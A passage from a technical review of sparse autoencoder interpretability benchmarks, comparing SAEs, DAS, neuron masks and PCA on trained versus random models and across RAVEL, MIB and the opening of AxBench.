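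One explanation is that a latent for a single token is very easy to describe. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* raised this objection and noted that the sampled latents from random models were all single-token latents. The thread also quotes a control Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token latents but could not make much sense of the others.

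Heap and colleagues tested this with the entropy of each latent's activations over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, measured on the texts that activate it most strongly. A latent that activates on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomized ones. For example, a latent in Pythia-6.9B at step 0 activated on "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes. Only the trained version of that model had latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score.

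The trained models therefore did contain something extra, which the average score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more. The paper's first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later one refers to the metrics instead.

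They also suggest why SAEs can reconstruct random activations so well. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where most entries of $z$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse vector $z$ is the same, so an SAE trained on the output could still recover it. Random networks may also add sparse structure. When the researchers passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output more sparsely than the input. The researchers do not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

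Reproducibility may be a better sign of learned structure than interpretability scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Interpretability scores could be high on the random model, even though SAEs trained on it from different random starting points did not find the same latents.

### SAEBench on Pythia-1B before and after training

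Heap and colleagues' experiment prompted Karvonen and colleagues to run a similar control with SAEBench. They trained two sets of TopK SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one on the finished model and one on the untrained step-0 version. Each SAE had 16,000 latents and was trained on 100 million tokens. They left out the unlearning and absorption metrics because an untrained model cannot answer biology questions or reliably represent first letters.

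The SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. SAEBench's version of that last metric, called detection, scores whole passages instead of highlighted tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why their result differs from the fuzzing result. But Heap and colleagues also report detection curves, and those were similar for trained and random models too, which hardly conflicts with the slight lead in SAEBench.

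A classifier using the whole residual stream reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the untrained one. If guessing gives 50 percent, the untrained model's score was 34 points above chance, about three quarters of the trained model's 44. Most of these tasks can evidently be done quite well from the words alone. High probing accuracy on a trained model is therefore weak evidence of learned concepts without the untrained score for comparison.

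For reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues had to replace the usual loss-recovered score, which means little for a model that cannot predict text. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones:

$$S_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{D_{\mathrm{abl}} - D_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{D_{\mathrm{abl}}}$$

$D_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is the divergence after setting the activations to zero, and $D_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is the divergence after replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction. The trained model had the higher score but also the larger $D_{\mathrm{SAE}}$, because its activations had more effect on the output. Comparing $D_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ alone would have made reconstruction look better on the untrained model.

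### Targeted probe perturbation

TPP was the exception: the SAEs from the untrained model scored higher. The metric starts with a classifier for each of several classes, such as five professions. For each class $i$, the researchers find the latents that contribute most to its classifier, set them to zero, and measure the accuracy of every classifier again. With $A_j$ as the original accuracy for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ as its accuracy after removing the latents of class $i$, the score is

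$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The SAEBench paper writes both subtractions in the opposite order, which would make a good SAE's score negative. The order used here matches the paper's statement that higher scores are better.

In an invented example with two classes, dentists and attorneys, both classifiers start at 90 percent accuracy. Removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier to 70 percent and the attorney classifier to 88 percent. Removing the attorney latents lowers the attorney classifier to 74 percent and leaves the dentist classifier at 90 percent. Accuracy falls by an average of 0.18 for the targeted class and 0.01 for the other, so TPP is 0.17.

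Karvonen and colleagues consider it potentially misleading to compare the trained and untrained models' TPP scores, because TPP measures changes in accuracy within one model and the classifiers on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy. They therefore reject the idea that the untrained model's higher score shows TPP to be a bad metric. Their caution is fair, but it does not explain why the untrained model scores higher, since a lower starting accuracy leaves less room for change and should limit the TPP score. Dividing by that room, as SCR does, would make the untrained model's lead larger.

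Two other effects could produce the higher score. A weak classifier may be unsure about more of its examples, so a small change flips more of them. The untrained model may also distinguish professions mostly by a few telltale words. If each word has its own latent, removing 20 latents could eliminate the evidence for one class without affecting the others. A trained model probably has more ways to recognize a dentist, including context, and some of the relevant latents would also help identify other medical professions. The paper does not test either explanation. If the second is correct, a high TPP score would show that the evidence for each class is narrow and separate, which does not always indicate a good SAE on a capable model.

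### What scores on different models can show

Karvonen and colleagues warn that SAEBench is for comparing SAEs on the same model, which also limits what the results that favor the trained model can show. They say SCR and TPP could mislead when compared across models, although elsewhere in the paper they write that SCR's formula allows fair comparison across models. The formula corrects for the room for improvement, but not for how hard the concept is to isolate in each model.

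The most useful evidence from the control is therefore a comparison within the untrained model, where the SAEs did about as well as direct probes of residual stream values, or worse. This suggests that the SAEs had not isolated abstract concepts, and the comparison doesn't depend on putting two models on one scale.

By the same reasoning, researchers can compare how methods rank on different ordinary subject models, but not their raw scores or the gaps between them. Suppose a method of quality $q$ scores $0.2 + 0.6q$ on model 1 and $0.1 + 0.3q$ on model 2. Methods with qualities of 0.8 and 0.6 then score 0.68 and 0.56 on model 1, but 0.34 and 0.28 on model 2. The scores halve and so does the gap, from 0.12 to 0.06, though neither method has become worse. The order stays the same, as it would on any scale where better methods score higher. A rank reversal therefore needs another explanation,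 such as noise, a metric that fails on one model, or a real interaction between method and model.

Researchers can therefore compare rankings made separately on two models, but a raw score of 0.40 on Gemma and 0.30 on Pythia does not show that an SAE works better on Gemma. This objection does not apply to the finding that Matryoshka SAEs lead on Gemma but not on Pythia-160M, because that finding compares varieties within each model. The Pythia-1B control used only TopK SAEs, so it cannot show how the varieties rank. It would be useful to score all seven varieties at step 0, because if Matryoshka SAEs led on SCR there too, their lead on Gemma would not necessarily come from concepts that Gemma had learned.

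### Random SAEs on trained models

Another kind of control keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE, so that all scores come from the same model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in the first and the encoder's in the second. In the third, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. They trained the rest of each SAE normally, on 500 million tokens.

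These are the average sparse probing accuracies over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, using a single latent per concept. Guessing would give 0.50.

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.752 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.689 |
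| Encoder frozen | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.713 |

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the SAE with a frozen decoder kept 87 percent of the fully trained SAE's accuracy above chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that scoring well on the standard metrics is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful latents. They argue that some of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

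Their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, though. Across all the variants, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing, 20 of 30 on RAVEL's editing test, and all 30 on explained variance. The headline figures also use the best baseline for each metric, which is the frozen decoder for sparse probing and the nearly frozen one for editing.

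The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $w_0$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction that training prefers. The latent can thus reach a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a concept has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any random start, which is correct but doesn't rule out this partial match. The encoder is also free to learn when each latent should activate. It is not very surprising, then, that this baseline scored 0.88 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE.

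The frozen encoder is a stricter test because it fixes what each latent responds to, apart from a threshold. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The metric can therefore distinguish trained latents from random ones on a trained model, even though scores barely differ between trained and random models.

RAVEL's editing test gave clear differences between the SAEs at only one of the three sites, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained SAE scored 0.720, the nearly frozen decoder 0.728 and the frozen decoder 0.554. At the other two sites, nearly all the scores lay between 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The edits at those two sites therefore mostly failed, whichever SAE the researchers used.

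*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applies a similar check to an SAE used to detect how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations. The SAE detected a change about 16 standard deviations beyond run-to-run noise. The study tested only one dictionary of random directions, matched to the SAE in width and sparsity, and it detected the change about as strongly, although on a different similarity measure. The paper therefore does not count the detection as evidence about the SAE's latents.

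Random baselines also help in comparing subject models, because each model's scores can be measured against its own baseline. In sparse probing, JumpReLU SAEs beat the best baseline by 0.002 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 0.077 at layer 19 of Gemma, and 0.030 at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The two Gemma layers differed from each other more than either differed from Llama. The ranking of the two trained varieties also changed within Gemma. BatchTopK scored 0.017 higher than JumpReLU at layer 12 but 0.007 lower at layer 19, and it scored 0.032 lower on Llama. With three runs each and standard deviations of around 0.03, all three gaps between the varieties could be noise. But a study that tested only layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama might have reported that the ranking reversed between models.

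## RAVEL and MIB's causal-variable track: one kind of test on several models

Since 2024, researchers have run RAVEL's test on five language models from three developers, but they changed the test almost every time, so most of the scores can't be compared across models. Scores from MIB's causal-variable track are more comparable, because it applies the same methods to two or three models on one version of RAVEL and some related tasks.

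### Changing the country and keeping the language

A model that completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" can usually also complete prompts about the city's language and continent. Much of this information is probably in a single vector, the residual stream at the last token of the city's name. RAVEL tests whether a method can find the part of that vector that encodes one fact, so that it can be changed without affecting the others.

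*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with activation patching. Suppose a researcher has used some method to pick out the part of a city's vector that holds its country. The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and saves the vector at "Tokyo". The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is in the country of" and overwrites the country part of the Paris vector with the country part of the Tokyo vector. The model should now answer "Japan". With the same edit, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

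The cause score is the share of edits that change the target fact as intended. The isolation score is the share that leave another fact alone. For a target attribute $A$, a first entity $E$ (Paris) and a second entity $E'$ (Tokyo),

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr[\text{answer} = A_{E'}], \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \operatorname*{mean}_{B \neq A}\, \Pr[\text{answer} = B_{E}]$$

Here $A_{E'}$ is Tokyo's value of the target attribute, and $B_E$ is Paris's value of some other attribute $B$. The final score is the average of the two:

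$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)]$$

If the country changes in 70 percent of the edits and the other facts survive in 60 percent, the score is 0.65.

An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, and higher when entities often share a value. For example, Lyon and Madrid are both in Europe, so an edit that did nothing would count as a successful change of continent.

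The dataset covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, with four to six attributes per kind. Huang and colleagues score every method twice, once on entities left out of training and once on new prompt wordings. They generally keep only the cases where the subject model answers correctly before any edit.

### Learned masks and distributed alignment search

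The simplest way to pick out part of a vector is to choose some of its individual numbers, which this literature calls neurons. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns the choice from examples. Each neuron $i$ gets a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the edited vector is

$$h' = (1 - m) \odot h_{\text{Paris}} + m \odot h_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts the mask until the model answers "Japan", and a penalty keeps the mask small. A temperature setting gradually pushes each $m_i$ toward 0 or 1, so by the end the edit either copies a neuron or leaves it alone. The same procedure can select SAE latents.

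Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions instead of choosing among existing neurons. It finds $k$ directions at right angles to one another, the rows of a matrix $R$, and copies only the vector's position along them:

$$h' = h_{\text{Paris}} + R^{\top}(R\,h_{\text{Tokyo}} - R\,h_{\text{Paris}})$$

A made-up example with two neurons shows why this can help. Suppose the model stores the country along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the language along (0.8, −0.6). Paris is at +1 on both and Tokyo is at −1 on both, so the Paris vector is (1.4, 0.2) and the Tokyo vector is (−1.4, −0.2). Copying Tokyo's first neuron into the Paris vector gives (−1.4, 0.2), which is −0.68 for country and −1.24 for language, so both facts flip. Copying only the second neuron flips neither. No mask over the two neurons can change the country alone. DAS can learn the direction (0.6, 0.8), and copying Tokyo's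 position along it gives (0.2, −1.4), which is −1 for country and still +1 for language.

In its basic form, DAS trains only on edits that should change the answer, so nothing stops it from picking up directions that also carry the language. Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, MDAS, with a second term for edits that should change nothing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MDAS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}} + \operatorname*{mean}_{B \neq A}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(B)$$

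Each term is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The same addition turns DBM into MDBM.

MDAS thus trains on almost exactly what the benchmark measures. SAEs learn their latents without labels, and researchers use supervision only to select which latents to copy. Researchers therefore often call DAS a skyline, an upper reference point for unsupervised methods.

### The first results, on Llama2-7B

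Huang and colleagues used Meta's Llama2-7B as their subject model. They tried every layer and reported each method's best score, here in percent.

| Method | Supervision | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (PCA) | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
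| DBM | Desired answers after edits | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | Desired answers after edits | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Desired answers after edits | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | Desired answers after edits | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA uses the directions along which the activations vary most, and the adversarial probe searches for the directions a classifier needs to predict the attribute. Scores rise fairly steadily with more supervision. MDAS scored highest while copying only about 4 percent of the vector's dimensions.

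The SAE scored slightly below 50, the score for leaving the model unchanged, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues chose its latents with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute. A latent can predict that Paris is in France even if the model doesn't use it to answer the question, whereas DBM selects neurons by the effect of editing them. The SAE also replaced the original vector with an imperfect reconstruction. It was modest by later standards, with 16,384 latents and about 100,000 training sentences for each kind of entity, while the SAEs in SAEBench were trained on 500 million tokens.

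Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. The Paris example is therefore one of the harder cases. Since the five methods have different training objectives, the difficulty probably lies in how Llama2-7B stores these facts.

Huang and colleagues warn that different interpretability methods could work better on models with a different architecture or training procedure. They advise anyone choosing a method for a new model to run RAVEL on that model first.

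### The test on other models

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tried the test on a far weaker model. They had to put five solved examples before every question, and they kept only the 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 Small got right. They tested four published SAEs and used a trained mask to select both latents and neurons, which removes the disadvantage that the classifier caused on Llama2-7B.

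At the two layers with detailed results, DAS scored between 94 and 96, and a mask over neurons scored between 71 and 73. The best SAE, a TopK SAE from OpenAI, scored between 70 and 73. The other three SAEs scored between 39 and 64.

DAS's higher score on GPT-2 Small than on Llama2-7B (56.5) doesn't show that it works better on GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 version requires separating only one pair of attributes, rather than up to six at once. Chaudhary and Geiger also split the pairs of cities at random, so the same 40 cities appear in training and testing.

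A score of around 72 may involve very little separation of country from continent, so the tie between neurons and the best SAE is also less informative than it looks. For country edits at layer 1, the mask copied 89 percent of the neurons. The model then gave the right country 96 percent of the time, but the right continent only 46 percent. Copying the whole vector would give roughly the same result if a little under half of the city pairs shared a continent. The OpenAI SAE's results were similar, at 95 and 51 percent.

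Some of the SAEs lost points because their reconstructions damaged the model even before any fact was edited. At layer 1, the model kept only about half of its correct answers about cities when its activations were replaced with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction. The Bloom SAE's disentangle score of 43 to 45 therefore reflects this damage as well as any mixing of country and continent in its latents.

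The next model brought a new method with it. In *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a second transformer reads a description such as "the country of a city" along with the subject model's activations on both prompts. It then decides which tokens to edit and which directions to copy. In the paper's example it pairs "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris". It obtains the directions by reflecting a fixed set $R'$ with a matrix that depends on a vector $v$, which it computes from the description and the prompts:

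$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2\,v v^{\top}}{v^{\top} v}\right)$$

A reflection keeps the directions at right angles. The main setting used 128 directions out of 4,096 dimensions.

Sun and colleagues report the best RAVEL results so far on Llama3-8B, and larger gains when they train a separate HyperDAS for each kind of entity. But a method this flexible can also score well without isolating the fact it should edit. The second transformer receives both that fact and the prompt, so it could learn to edit only when the two match. The isolation score would then be perfect even if the directions carried every fact about the city. Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt to block a trivial solution, and they discuss the wider risk that powerful methods inject new information into the model instead of finding what is already there.

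Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on Gemma-2-2B in SAEBench, training a binary mask over the latents as Chaudhary and Geiger did. In their results, SAEs with more than 400 active latents tended to score best on RAVEL, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. They suspect that each active latent in a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts. An SAE's RAVEL score may therefore depend on its sparsity, which also differs between published suites.

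| Subject model | Researchers | Facts tested | How SAE latents are selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Huang and colleagues | Four to six attributes of five kinds of entity | Linear classifier |
| GPT-2 Small | Chaudhary and Geiger | Country and continent of 40 cities | Trained mask |
| Llama3-8B | Sun and colleagues | Five kinds of entity | HyperDAS learns its own directions |
| Gemma-2-2B | Karvonen and colleagues | Cities and Nobel laureates | Trained mask |
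| Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | Mueller and colleagues | Country, continent and language of cities | Trained mask |

The SAE score of 48.6 on Llama2-7B can't be compared directly with the 72 that Korznikov and colleagues measured for a trained SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, because the facts, the selection of latents and the training of the SAEs differed as well as the model. The order of the methods is more informative. On both Llama2-7B and GPT-2 Small, DAS came first, a mask over neurons did worse, and SAEs did no better than the neurons.

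### From one fact to a hypothesized algorithm

Mueller and colleagues extend the Paris test to any task whose steps a researcher can write down. The researcher first proposes an algorithm with named variables. In RAVEL, the algorithm looks up a city's country, continent and language and returns the one requested in the prompt. A method then has to find the part of the model that corresponds to one variable.

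The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of edits after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the first input and $c$ is the counterfactual input. $\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer to $b$ when the variable $X$ takes its value from $c$. $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the language model's answer to $b$ when the corresponding part of its activations, $\Pi$, comes from $c$. In the addition example from the first section, both should give 32 for 17 + 25 when the carry comes from 30 + 47.

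For RAVEL, half of the prompts ask about the edited fact and half ask about another fact, so IIA gives equal weight to causing a change and leaving other facts alone, as the original score does. Half of the counterfactual inputs are questions about a different attribute, and half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city.

Mueller and colleagues use two multiple-choice tasks to test the hypothesis that a model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer to one question is the third option, C, and the right answer to a second question is the first option, which has the letter Q. Copying the position from the model's run on the second question into its run on the first should make it answer A, the letter of the first option there. Copying the letter instead should make it answer Q. One task, MCQA, has only about 100 simple examples,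 and the other, ARC (Easy), uses school science questions.

Mueller and colleagues test each model only on the RAVEL prompts it answers correctly, so the questions differ between models. Gemma-2-2B answers 70.5 percent of the prompts correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answers 66.5 percent. From these figures alone, the share that both models answer correctly could be anywhere from 37 to 66.5 percent. If more prompts about famous cities remain for one model, its test may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the method being tested.

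### Five methods on Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5

Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with learned masks over neurons, principal components and SAE latents, and with copying the full vector. The table gives each method's IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with its best layer in parentheses.

| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
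| RAVEL, continent | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL, language | Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
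| ARC (Easy), letter | Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| ARC (Easy), position | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| MCQA, letter | Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
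| | Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| MCQA, position | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

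On RAVEL, results for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 are very similar. DAS scores 75 on continent and SAE latents score 64 on both models. DAS leads by 8 points on country for both, and by 9 and 8 points on language. Across all eight variables and both models, DAS has a higher average than SAE latents in 15 of 16 cases, with carrying on Gemma-2 the only exception.

The comparison between SAE latents and neurons is even more consistent, with neurons scoring higher in all 16 cases, though sometimes by only a point. Mueller and colleagues state in the abstract of the published paper, without naming a model, that SAE features are no better than neurons. The results for both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 support that statement, at least for these tasks and SAEs. But the 16 cases are not independent, because several use the same questions, and the table gives no margins of error.

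For the country variable, the SAE averages of 49 and 50 are no better than the score of about 50 that leaving the model unchanged would give. DAS scores only 57 and 58. Country was also one of the hard attributes on Llama2-7B.

Whether PCA or SAE latents score higher depends more on the task than on the model. SAE latents score 1 to 3 points higher on RAVEL in both models, while PCA scores 8 to 17 points higher on ARC in both. PCA scores about 15 points lower on the MCQA letter in both models, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that 100 examples are too few to find good principal components. The ranking does differ between models on the MCQA position, where PCA scores 1 point higher on Gemma-2 and 5 points lower on Llama-3.1, but a one-point difference on such a small dataset could easily be noise.

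Averaging over layers favors methods that work at many layers. On Qwen-2.5, the neuron mask averages 46 on the MCQA letter, 40 points behind DAS. But at its best layer it reaches 94, against 95 for DAS, so the two methods are nearly equal for someone who can choose the layer. A high best-layer score is also easy to get for the letter. Copying the full vector at the last token of the last layer must produce the counterfactual letter, because that vector already determines the next token.

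DAS most likely leads because it is supervised, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. It learns its directions from the desired answers, while the masks can only choose among directions that already exist. That advantage should carry over to most models, so DAS's lead is relatively easy to reproduce. Reproducing it does not show that a narrower ranking, such as Matryoshka SAEs over BatchTopK SAEs, would also carry over.

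Mueller and colleagues also trained the methods differently on the two models. For RAVEL, they used about 30,000 examples in batches of 128 for Llama-3.1 and 32 for Gemma-2, which works out to roughly 230 updates for Llama and 940 for Gemma. For ARC, it was about 560 updates for Llama and 375 for Gemma. They did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so small gaps between models could come from training.

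The last task covers only GPT-2 Small and has no SAE results. It uses sentences in which one person gives something to another, and tests whether a method can separate the identity of the giver's name from its position in the sentence. The score is a squared error, so lower is better. DAS again comes first, but only slightly on position, where its error is 2.20 against 2.22 for the neuron mask. On identity, the errors are 2.08 and 2.35.

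### Carrying in addition

Addition is the only task in the track where Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 clearly differ. DAS averages 54 on Llama-3.1, ahead of the neuron mask at 47 and the SAE latents at 38. On Gemma-2 it averages 31, slightly behind the neuron mask at 33 and the SAE latents at 32. The reversal looks larger at the best layers, where DAS leads the SAE latents by 10 points on Llama-3.1 and trails them by 9 on Gemma-2.

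This apparent rank reversal is weak evidence about which method is better, because all the methods failed on Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues regard all the Gemma-2 results as chance level, and the design of the test supports them. Half of the counterfactual inputs are random, and copying the carry from a random input should leave the answer unchanged about half the time. The other half of the inputs always require the answer to change. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 25, not far below the Gemma-2 averages of 29 to 33.

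Mueller and colleagues think the difference between the models probably comes from tokenization. Llama-3.1's tokenizer keeps 25 as one token, while Gemma-2's splits it into 2 and 5. The methods search at the last token of the second number and at the last token of the prompt. At the last token of the second number, Llama's vector belongs to the whole number 25 and Gemma's only to the digit 5, though Gemma's vector can also contain information from earlier tokens. So the same edit affects a different stage of the calculation in each model.

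A low IIA can also mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong. If Gemma-2 adds numbers without representing a carry, no method can find one. Mueller and colleagues raise this possibility for both models. They also suggest that the carry might be encoded nonlinearly, in which case DAS and the masks would all miss it. This is less of a problem for the multiple-choice tasks, where DAS scores well enough to make the two-step algorithm plausible in all three models.

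Llama's higher score is not good evidence of a carry either. In the pairs where the answer must change, the carry and the tens digit of the answer change together, so a method can succeed by copying the tens digit. Mueller and colleagues think DAS did this, because it failed completely on Llama-3.1 with random counterfactuals. A method that found only the tens digit would pass nearly all of the pairs where the answer must change and perhaps one in ten of the random ones, for a score of about 55. DAS averaged 54 and reached 65 at its best layer, so copying the tens digit could account for most of its result.

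The addition scores therefore depend on the subject model, but not in a way that helps in choosing between DAS and SAEs. A fairer test would use a second model whose tokenizer also encodes 25 as one token, and would score the random pairs separately.

### The SAE suite changes with the model

Scores in the neurons, DAS and PCA columns differ between models because of the model and the training done on it. Scores in the SAE column also differ because different teams trained Gemma Scope and Llama Scope with different recipes. There are no SAE results for Qwen-2.5, so it can't serve as a third model to help separate the quality of the SAE suite from the effect of the model.

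This problem remains even when scores are equal. SAE latents score 64 on the continent attribute for both models, but one model's facts could be harder to separate and its SAE suite better, so that the two differences offset each other. Ruling this out would require matched SAEs like those in SAEBench.

The neuron mask provides a partial check because it doesn't use an SAE. Excluding the carry variable, SAE latents score an average of 7.3 points below neurons on Gemma-2 and 7.0 points below on Llama-3.1. If one SAE suite were much worse than the other, these gaps would probably differ more, unless differences between the models happened to offset it. The lower scores of SAE latents here are therefore probably not specific to Gemma Scope.

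That finding is stronger because Mueller and colleagues, when they edit SAE latents, add back the part of the original vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The poor reconstructions that hurt some SAEs on GPT-2 Small therefore cannot explain the low SAE scores in MIB. The SAEs may still lose points because the missing part holds some of the fact. For example, if it holds part of what makes Paris French, that part stays in place when the latents change to Tokyo's.

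### Edits that affect several concepts

RAVEL and MIB test whether an edit disturbs a short list of other facts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this more generally in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, with concepts such as sentiment, subject area, tense and grammatical voice. They first used SAEs, probes and other methods to measure which concepts each feature responded to. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features.

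They then steered the features and checked what else changed. Steering one feature often affected several concepts, even in idealized settings. For example, turning up a feature that activates only on positive reviews could also change a sentence's tense. The effect of steering one feature depended little on whether another was steered too. The researchers conclude that neither a selective response nor separate directions are enough to show that a feature controls only one concept.

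The isolation score therefore depends on which attributes it covers. Huang and colleagues include six attributes for cities, but MIB keeps only three. A country edit that also moved Paris to Tokyo's time zone would lower the score in the original RAVEL but not in MIB, where the isolation test for country covers only continent and language.

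## AxBench: test concepts taken from the SAEs of the model under test

AxBench covers a much wider range of content than RAVEL and MIB, which mostly score short answers to questions with a known solution. It tests whether a method can detect any of 2,000 concepts in a text, and whether it can make a model work the concept into an answer about something else. In its best-known result, SAEs steer worse than simple baselines. That result covers only Gemma 2, and both the SAEs and the test concepts come from Gemma Scope.

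### How latents become test concepts

Wu and colleagues run every method at four sites: layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Layer 20 is near the middle of the 9B model, which has 42 layers, but late in the 2B model, where the middle site is layer 10.

For each site, AxBench takes 500 latents from the Gemma Scope SAE at that layer, along with their descriptions, which were written by a language model. A typical description is "terms related to apple trees". Each description becomes a test concept, and the latent it describes is used to test the SAE on that concept. Each site has its own list, so moving from one site to another changes the concepts tested as well as the layer or the model.

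The other methods need training data, so each concept comes with 144 generated examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answers an instruction and includes the concept. The other half are ordinary answers from the model being steered. A method trained on these examples could learn differences in style between the two models along with the concept, and those differences would change with the model being steered.

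### The methods

For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the subject model to include the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the user's request. Full finetuning adjusts all the model's weights on the examples that contain the concept. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, A B$$

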